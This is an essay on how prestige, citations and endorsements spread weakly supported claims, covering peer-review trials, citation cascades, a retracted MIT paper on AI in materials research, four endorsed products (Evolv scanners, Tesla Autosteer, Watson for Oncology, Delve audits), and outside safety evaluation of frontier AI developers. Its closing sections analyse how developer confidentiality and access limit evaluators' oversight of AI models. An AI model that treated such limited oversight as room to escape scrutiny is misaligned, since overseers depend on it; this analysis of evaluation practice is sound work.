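Evidence suggests that hiding authors' names from reviewers reduces bias a little. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports a randomised trial at the British Ecological Society in which reviewers were less biased when they could not see who the authors were. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers saw names, although the conferences it compared may differ in other ways.

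Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) describes an analysis in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than one might hope and reviewers disagreed more with one another. The extra disagreement could be a benefit, although the article treats it as a loss of reliability. Two reviewers who both favour a famous author will agree even if neither has read the paper closely. Without the name, their scores depend more on what each found in the paper, so an editor who averages the scores may learn more.

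In the experiment with 530 submissions, the two review systems agreed on only 40% of their top-rated papers, partly because of noise in the scores. Hiding authors' names also doesn't make reviewers better at spotting flaws.

The most famous authors are also the hardest to anonymize. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software identified who wrote 40 to 50% of anonymous papers, and 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Voluntary anonymity has a related problem. The Living Library's *Nudging Science Towards Fairer Evaluations* describes a study of 156,015 submissions to physics journals whose publisher encouraged but did not require authors to remove their names. More prestigious authors were less likely to do so. If AI vendors could choose whether to hide their investors from a purchasing committee, those with famous investors would presumably name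 them.

Reviewers who have already formed an opinion may be less sensitive to names. At the web search conference, all reviewers saw the authors' names after submitting their scores. Those who had not seen the names before then changed 41 scores, and those who had seen them from the start changed 32, which is not a significant difference. Tomkins and colleagues did not report whether the changes favoured famous authors, so this is only weak evidence that a purchasing committee could safely learn the names after scoring a product.

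### How a weak claim became an accepted fact

Favouring famous authors is unfair to other authors, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone believe something false. Citations make the spread of a doubtful claim easier to trace, because they publicly record whom scientists relied on.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce abnormal amounts of beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 papers in the main medical database that discussed the claim and mapped 675 citations among them.

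Ten papers contained the most important data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. For example, three independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them, and five or fewer in each of the other seven. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

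Review articles did much to spread the claim. They contained no new data on it, but later authors cited them as support. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, and found that 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by a single research group. There were about 220,000 supporting chains and only 28 critical ones. The 220,000 figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a single new citation can add thousands of chains.

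Some papers misreported their sources' findings. One study found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Elsewhere, a hypothesis came to be treated as fact only because a later paper cited it as one. Greenberg also found selective or distorted citation in eight of nine funded grant proposals, so the claim helped researchers obtain funding too.

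Greenberg suggests that this was possibly an information cascade, but many who repeated the claim may never have seen the contrary evidence, which no review article mentioned. But the laboratory behind the four supporting papers had itself produced two of the six critical papers. Its members never cited one of those again, although they cited other papers with data on the protein 104 times. It is unclear from the citations whether they had rejected their own finding for good reasons or preferred not to mention it.

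In this case, supporting citations multiplied sevenfold between 1996 and 2007 even though the critical papers were public from the start. In theory, a little public evidence should have broken the cascade. Publishing a failed test of an AI system may have just as little effect if buyers read only summaries that leave it out.

Greenberg did not measure the fame of the laboratory or test whether the claim was true, and a single case cannot show how common the pattern is. Researchers have since used the same method to find other cases. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that 51 studies of surgery to remove cancer that had spread to the lungs cited one another heavily. An article that questioned whether the surgery worked received only two citations.

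Prestige plays a clearer part in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025). The study examined about 3,700 documents connected with the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these numbers contained supporting data, and some did not contain the numbers at all. Works by at least six authors cited a United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it.

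The most cited source was Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It holds relevant data, but its figures for irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and most have not changed since 1995. Puy and colleagues suggest people may have cited Aquastat more for its influence than for its data.

The statistics may still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from many datasets, the share of water ranged from 45 to 90% and the share of wheat and maize from 18 to 50%. Both familiar numbers fall within those ranges, but the citations had made them look much more certain than they were. The same could happen to a true but unverified safety claim.

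### When reviewers see one another's opinions

If experts simply followed whoever spoke first, an early endorser would have great power over them. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of whether this happens at ICML, a leading machine learning conference where reviewers submit their own reviews and then discuss the paper online. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For half of them, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

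If the first opinion had undue influence, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first half. Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of this. The result counts against the idea that experts herd whenever they can. But unlike the people in the cascade models, the ICML reviewers had all studied the paper and written down a judgement before any of them spoke. The trial also did not vary how famous the first speaker was.

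Reviewers still influence one another in other ways. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a randomised study by Teplitskiy and co-authors in which other people's opinions strongly affected experts' evaluations. They also cite Hofer and co-authors, who had pairs of doctors review the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between different pairs. If discussion had led each pair towards the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

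Negative evaluations may influence experts more than positive ones. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two field experiments with 369 experts who were scoring 97 research proposals for real grants. After scoring a proposal, the experts saw scores from others that were either higher or lower than their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Seeing lower scores also led them to look harder for weaknesses.

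This is some evidence against the view that endorsements routinely outweigh warnings. A purchasing committee that sees both a famous fund's investment and a report of missed patients might give the report more weight. But the experts in these experiments received the negative opinions directly, while most readers of the muscle disease literature did not. Lane and colleagues also did not test criticism against praise from someone famous.

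### A celebrated paper about AI in a materials laboratory

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The claim was about productivity, but a safety claim could spread in the same way.

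Two of MIT's most respected economists praised the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic" in *The Wall Street Journal* that December, and David Autor said he was "floored". The paper had not yet passed peer review. It did not name the company, so readers could not easily check whether the experiment had taken place.

According to the same newspaper, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in February.

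The public learned of the problem on 16 May 2025, when MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor also disowned the paper. MIT asked for it to be removed from the preprint site that hosted it and from consideration at the journal where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it, and said that he was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy in declining to publish the review's findings, so outsiders don't know exactly why it rejected the data.

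Most people who repeated the results probably had no evidence against them. Acemoglu and Autor could judge the economic reasoning, but readers may have assumed their praise covered more than that. It took someone who knew about materials to ask whether such a laboratory was plausible.

The correction came within about six months, much sooner than in the muscle disease case, partly because the person with doubts took them directly to the endorsers, who acted on them. But for more than three months after MIT began its review, people outside MIT kept citing the paper without knowing that the economists who had praised it now had doubts.

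## Case reports: four endorsed AI products whose claims were later checked

A weapons scanner, a driver-assistance system, a program that recommends cancer treatments, and a service that prepares companies for security audits all have histories much like that of the MIT paper. Each of these four commercial products had a different kind of endorser. Internal documents or data on all four later became public, so we can work out roughly who knew what while the endorsements were still persuading people.

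### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys. Schools, stadiums and hospitals buy them because people don't have to empty their pockets. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the company had signatures "for all the weapons that are out there".

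The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, endorsed the scanner in a March 2022 report, giving it a score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party", and George cited the score on a call with investors.

IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test, which took place in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, Evolv paid for the test, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. Evolv's staff drafted the scoring criteria and kept revising them until the day before the test. The staff then commented on the report through at least 14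 drafts and marked passages for deletion.

The result was a public report and a longer one that Evolv controlled. IPVM found that knife detection had scored 1.3 out of 3 in the private version. The public version combined it with seven other tests on metal objects into one score of 2.7. If that was a simple average, the other seven tests averaged 2.9, and readers could not have told from the combined score that one test had gone so badly. The knife result had even less effect on the overall score, which gave an icon warning of a lost connection the same weight as knife detection. Only the private version included the evaluators' recommendation of "full transparency" towards potential customers.

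News reports give two figures for knives. IPVM says the scanner detected 53% of all the knives tested, while NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives an overall rate of 58%. The 58% probably comes from 24 walkthroughs with large knives. BBC News reports that the scanner missed 42% of these, which would be ten misses and 14 detections. The 53% seems to cover a wider set of knives, since IPVM noticed some shorter blades in the test photographs. The difference is too small to matter much, because with only 24 walkthroughs, a measured rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

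Evolv did not dispute the private results. It told IPVM that it had never requested a change to a score, that customers could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement, and that publishing the details would give attackers a "blueprint". However, IPVM found an email from the day before publication in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete one of the lower scores. NCS4 left the score in. NCS4 said Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. It also said that it did not endorse products and that the exercise was not "a validation of capabilities".

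Evolv had a point about security, since a list of the knives that get through would help someone carrying one. But NCS4 could have reported the miss rate without naming the knives, as BBC News did. Despite NCS4's disclaimer, a school that saw the score in Evolv's publicity would have taken it as approval. Evolv had a similar disagreement with Metrix NDT, a British company that tested the scanner. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv said that Metrix had "tested and validated" the system. Metrix replied that it had run tests but that judging the results was outside its remit.

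The university released the private report by mistake in response to a public records request, and IPVM and the BBC published the main findings in autumn 2022. WCNC Charlotte, a local television station, reported that Columbus City Schools had not received the report before buying scanners, even though the test had taken place in their own city.

Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina, which had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv, knew more about the scanners. The district said that by August 2022 it was aware of their "strengths/shortcomings" from Evolv, other customers and its own experience, but it could not say when it had learned of the NCS4 results. It kept the scanners and had a reasonable argument for doing so, since it had bought them to stop guns and the private report showed that they found almost every gun. Staff had found three guns on campus so far that school year,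 compared with 31 the year before. That drop is encouraging, but nobody knows how many weapons got past the scanners.

In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through a scanner. Officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, which produced a 50% false alarm rate, and the district then removed the scanners. The superintendent later told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives" (BBC News, *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*).

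In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused Evolv of making false claims about what its scanners could detect. NBC Chicago reports that the FTC also accused the company of removing negative information from the NCS4 report. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed to stop misrepresenting its products and their test results, and to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv said the case concerned past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the scanners' basic effectiveness.

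Many schools wanted to keep their Evolv scanners. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, quotes satisfied officials from several districts, including one in Madera, California, who had asked police officers to carry "every weapon imaginable" through the machines. But an investment fund affiliated with their publisher owned Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news about the company. They also wrote within weeks of the settlement, when schools had barely had time to cancel. The option to cancel covered few schools and excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners. Evolv put the affected contracts at about 4% of its recurring revenue.

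The same article includes less flattering data from Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, the scanners there raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Nearly one scan in four set off an alert, and about one alert in 270 was a real weapon. Administrators complained about the false alarms but still defended the system. They could count the weapons it found but would usually not learn of any it missed.

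### Tesla's Autosteer

Autosteer, part of Tesla's Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane, but the driver is still supposed to watch the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after a driver using it died in Florida in May 2016. It closed the investigation in January 2017 and reported that the cars' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

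This was a much stronger endorsement than a finding of no defect. NHTSA published the two crash rates but not the numbers of crashes and miles behind them, so outsiders could not check the calculation. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted the sentence the same day, and Bloomberg ran the headline "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". According to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, for about a year and a half Tesla kept citing the figure after crashes.

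Randy Whitfield, who runs a small statistics firm, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 and sued when it did not answer. NHTSA then refused, arguing partly that disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position and that the calculation was part of its confidential deliberations. The judge was unpersuaded, writing that the investigator seemed to have "performed a straightforward mathematical calculation". NHTSA released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

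*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) is Whitfield's reanalysis. NHTSA had compared the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after Autosteer was installed. An accurate comparison required each car's mileage at installation, which Tesla had not supplied for most cars.

Suppose Tesla's last reading for a car before Autosteer was installed was 1,000 miles, and its first reading afterwards was 9,000. NHTSA would have counted the first 1,000 miles as "before", started counting "after" at 9,000, and left out the 8,000 in between. It would still have counted any crash during those 8,000 miles. Leaving out miles while keeping crashes makes a crash rate look too high, and most of the missing miles affected the "before" rate.

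| Mileage data available | Cars | Crashes and miles before Autosteer | Crashes and miles after Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Gap between the readings before and after | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading on either side of installation | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
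| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

In the bottom row, the crash rate falls 39%, from 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 crashes before Autosteer involved cars with no recorded "before" miles. Without the two groups that include these cars, the rate falls only 11%, from about 1.05 to about 0.94.

Even for the remaining cars, NHTSA counted roughly 58 million miles as neither before nor after Autosteer was installed. The crash rate fell by about 40% if all those miles came after installation, rose by about 70% if they all came before, and barely changed if they were split evenly. So the data cannot show whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common.

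Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%. This does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, as some people have claimed, because these cars are only 13% of the total and were not chosen at random. There were also so few crashes that, from chance alone, the true change could be anywhere from a rise of about 4% to more than a doubling. Cars wrecked before Autosteer became available never received it, so they are missing from the data, which makes the earlier crash rate look lower than it was. Whitfield also found that cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect. He said he could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

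A better study would have compared these cars with the same models without Autopilot. Whitfield cites some independent evidence from insurance records. A 2018 analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer collision claims when Autopilot was enabled but no significant change in injury claims.

By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own 2017 calculation "cursory." It later studied Autopilot much more thoroughly. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 109 cases, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, and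 Tesla issued a recall in December 2023.

These findings don't establish that cars with Autopilot crash more often than other cars. NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The 2017 calculation also used airbag crashes, so even with perfect mileage data it would have missed most crashes that didn't set off airbags.

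Until late 2018, only NHTSA and Tesla had the spreadsheet. Perhaps neither had noticed the missing miles. In that case, nobody was hiding a known error, but NHTSA's refusal to release the data kept others from finding it.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer system became famous in 2011 when it beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The following year, IBM began working with Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, one of the world's most respected cancer hospitals. The hospital's doctors trained Watson for Oncology, a program that took in a patient's details and ranked possible treatments. IBM sold it as a way for hospitals anywhere to draw on Sloan Kettering's expertise.

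Sloan Kettering was therefore both the endorser and one of the makers. The program was supposed to reproduce the judgement of its specialists, who were well qualified to say what they would prescribe. But because they had taught the program their own preferences, their approval was not an independent check on it. One of the lead trainers told the health news site STAT in 2017, "We are not at all hesitant about inserting our bias." STAT found that IBM had published no study of how the program affected patients.

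The existing studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. In a study from Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson and the hospital's specialists agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Several of that study's authors worked for IBM. Doctors at a Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33% and dropped the program. Disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since countries have different guidelines and can afford different drugs. But the Danish doctors ran their own trial and acted on the results despite Watson's association with Sloan Kettering.

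In July 2018 STAT reported on internal slides that an IBM health executive had presented the previous summer. According to the slides, IBM specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. In one example, Watson suggested treating a lung cancer patient who was bleeding severely with a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Engineers and Sloan Kettering doctors had trained Watson on invented patients, and the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The recommendations for each type of cancer reflected the views of a few specialists.

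Sloan Kettering said this patient was hypothetical and part of a test, and no evidence emerged that the program had harmed anyone. IBM said it had improved the product in response to feedback. Testing is meant to find bad recommendations, so the slides alone don't prove that the version in hospitals was dangerous. But they do show that IBM had serious doubts about the program while selling it to hospitals that had not heard about those doubts.

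Some customers also had doubts. The slides quoted a doctor at a hospital in Jupiter, Florida, who told IBM that the product was useless for most cases and added, "We bought it for marketing." The hospital had announced its adoption of Watson in 2017, and other hospitals could see that announcement without knowing about the doctor's complaint. If the hospital bought Watson for marketing, its announcement was not evidence that it thought the program gave good advice.

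IBM said about 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology in 2018. The company sold much of its health data business in 2022. The revelations probably hurt the product somewhat, but its poor fit with local practice and the work of entering patients' details would have hurt it anyway.

### Delve's security audits

Delve's case differs from the other three because the certificates concerned the security of companies' data, not whether an AI system behaves safely, and because the allegations against Delve are disputed.

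Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies pass security audits. The most common of these in the United States is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company has the security measures it claims to have. Large customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy. Delve promised to use AI to get companies through the process in days instead of months. Its clients included the AI companies Lovable, Bland and 11x. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator backed Delve in 2024, and the investment firm Insight Partners led a $32 million funding round in July 2025 that valued Delve at $300 million.

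In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former client of Delve alleged that the company fabricated evidence of security work and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed them without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The main evidence was 494 SOC 2 reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The same clumsy sentence appeared in 493 of them. The leak included 259 reports of a type in which the auditor tests whether security measures worked over a period of months. All 259 said that the client had made no significant changes to key staff and had lost no customers, and all contained the same grammatical mistake.

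Delve denied the allegations. It responded that compliance companies commonly use templates, clients finalise their own material, and independent auditors do the audits, as Sherry summarises in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for *Inc.* magazine. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026). Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Sherry adds that some people suspected the anonymous author of having ties to a competitor.

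Templates could easily explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words. They explain the identical test results less convincingly, since it is very unlikely that 259 companies all went months without losing a customer or changing a senior employee. However, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could have corrected them before signing. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working notes would do much to settle the matter. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the claims as allegations in May 2026.

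DeepDelver's account of being a Delve client describes how the company overcame doubts by naming well-known customers. During the sales call, Delve's staff named Lovable, Bland and other customers within minutes. DeepDelver saw many warning signs only in hindsight, and reasoned at the time that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, it had to be doing something right. Later, DeepDelver's company worried that the ready-made evidence it was accepting would never pass an audit. Delve named its well-known customers again, which "ended up wearing us down".

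The company had first overruled its own evidence, and later it concealed evidence from others. When potential customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software filled in answers that the author knew were false, such as a claim that the company had carried out a 200-hour test of its defences. Correcting them might have lost the company the sales. "We kept our mouths shut," the author wrote. The potential customers therefore never learned that the answers were false and, unlike the company, had no contrary evidence to consider. This account is one anonymous person's recollection, written after the author had turned against Delve, but it includes admissions that embarrass the author's own employer.

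The author's silence had more to do with money than reputation. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about the software industry, calls such compliance regimes "intentionally viral". A company that needs a certificate to win customers often has to ask its own suppliers for one, so a bad certificate can reassure people several steps away from the original audit.

Within days of the post, 11x said it would replace Delve and Bland said it was hiring an independent auditor. Wispr Flow, another AI company, said an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation", and hired one of Delve's rivals. Lovable said it had already left in late 2025. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed it had asked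 Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways".

An early investor would have had little reason to read a client's audit report before investing. Y Combinator's withdrawal does not establish that the allegations are true, but anyone who had treated its backing as evidence that the certificates were sound should have stopped doing so once it withdrew.

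### Withheld or overruled

| Product | Endorser | Who had contrary evidence first | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanner | University test centre | Evolv, NCS4 and the evaluators | Accidental release, about a year after the test |
| Tesla Autosteer | Road safety regulator | NHTSA and Tesla, perhaps without realising it | Lawsuit and reanalysis, two years after the claim |
| Watson for Oncology | Partner hospital | IBM and some customers | Leaked slides, about a year after IBM staff saw them |
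| Delve (disputed) | Investors and well-known clients | Some clients and, if the allegations are true, Delve | Leaked reports and an anonymous post about three months later |

In all four cases, most observers relied on the endorsement without access to the most important evidence. Evolv and NCS4 left the knife results out of the public report, NHTSA refused to release its data, and IBM kept its slides internal. If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients' customers had no way of knowing that the audits lacked substance.

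Fewer observers clearly had contrary evidence and acted against it. The best example is DeepDelver's company, where the author says outright that other customers' names made the difference. Charlotte's schools also went ahead despite knowing of some shortcomings, but they cared most about guns and didn't suggest that NCS4's score had influenced them. The clearest cases of silence are DeepDelver's company and the doctor in Florida, who complained to IBM while other hospitals saw only the announcement.

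This count probably exaggerates how common withholding is. A hidden report leaves documents that a journalist can request or an employee can leak, while a purchasing committee that dismisses a nurse's warning may leave no record, and its members have little reason to describe the meeting to a reporter. All four products are also here because somebody eventually exposed a problem, so they don't show how often endorsements of AI products are sound.

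Still, better reasoning by buyers would have done little to help Columbus or the people who read NHTSA's announcement. Columbus needed the private report, and NHTSA's readers needed the mileage data. Both became public only because US law lets people request public records, and even then the report was released by mistake and the data came out only after a lawsuit. That law would not have covered IBM's slides or Delve's files, which belonged to private companies.

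### What customers did after exposure

If these endorsements had started information cascades, credible bad news should have broken them easily, because a cascade rests on little evidence. Delve's case fits this prediction well, since some clients announced within days of the allegations, before anyone had proved them, that they were leaving or checking their audits.

Delve's clients might have left even if they had trusted it completely. A security certificate is useful only if other companies accept it, so once customers began to doubt Delve's audits, even a client who thought the audits were sound had good reason to get a new certificate. FTX's depositors had a similar reason to withdraw their money when others did.

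Evolv's customers stayed loyal after the leaked report in 2022 and the FTC's action two years later. This does not contradict the prediction, because the cascade models concern people who have yet to decide and who have little evidence of their own. A school that has used a scanner for a year, by contrast, has seen it find weapons and may have run its own tests. If the school cancels, it has to put something else at the door. As one email from Dorchester County put it, "Doing nothing was NOT an option." The school has usually also signed a contract for several years.

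The loyalty of existing customers therefore shows little about whether NCS4's score once started a cascade. Better evidence would be how many districts bought their first scanners before and after autumn 2022, and whether they had read the private report. Evolv told Cera and Koppelman in late 2024 that its customer base was still growing. The new districts may have known about the scanners' problems with knives and made a considered choice to buy them for detecting guns. Or they may have seen only NCS4's score of 2.84, even though the unfavorable findings had been public for two years.

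## The record of outside evaluation at frontier AI developers

Anyone can read what outside evaluators have published about the leading AI models, whereas Columbus City Schools bought Evolv's scanners without seeing the private report on them. Publication may still achieve little if nobody acts on bad results, or if people treat an evaluator's mere involvement as a sign that a model is safe.

### How companies respond to bad findings

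The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, examines whether developers act on what evaluators find. Casper's team collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

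The team classified 211 of the findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result that concerned a model or developer readers could identify and indicated a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

The team then looked for a response from the company to each finding, counting one only if the company had publicly described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

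The 86% of findings counted as having no company response may include problems that companies fixed without crediting the evaluator. A company may also have found the same flaw itself, or withdrawn the model for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, so some fixes may be finished before there is a published finding to respond to. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share left unaddressed would be 43%.

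The number also depends on judgements about which measures are proportionate. And since the reports averaged two or three findings each, some of the 154 may describe the same weakness.

A customer who reads about a serious flaw usually can't find out whether the company fixed it. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. The study did not examine whether customers trusted a model more because somebody had evaluated it.

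### Evaluation as a reason for trust

Developers say they hope outside evaluation will increase trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as one reason for inviting experts to test its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Those conclusions can tell the public a good deal, but people have to rely on the evaluator for whatever remains secret.

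Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic's employees and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

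In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) said the review had not changed its conclusions, and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on such information. METR therefore told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

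Nobody seems to have measured how many people read these warnings, or whether buyers treat an evaluator's name as approval. Many people expect too much of financial audits, so some probably expect too much of AI evaluations too.

### What evaluators depend on

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with assessors, which require them to get written approval before publishing and treat results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

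In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. METR had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds, and when it described how the company followed up, it compared a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR (2025) did so and disclosed the change. The deletion did not affect METR's conclusions, but it removed a little useful evidence about how OpenAI had responded to advice.

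It is harder to know how often developers block a whole report, because the Belfer Center's sample contains only published ones.

Some evaluators have also worked for the companies they evaluate, or may want to in the future. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points to a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. Such a person may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, but also knows better than most where to look for problems. Banning everyone with recent experience at a developer would make evaluators more independent but probably less competent.

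### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined the company unusually closely to assess how much AI was speeding up its work on new AI models. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could become dangerous faster than people can test them.

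Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, says the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The assessors held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment.

Anthropic gave METR what it had called "employee-like access". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models for its own testing. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this.

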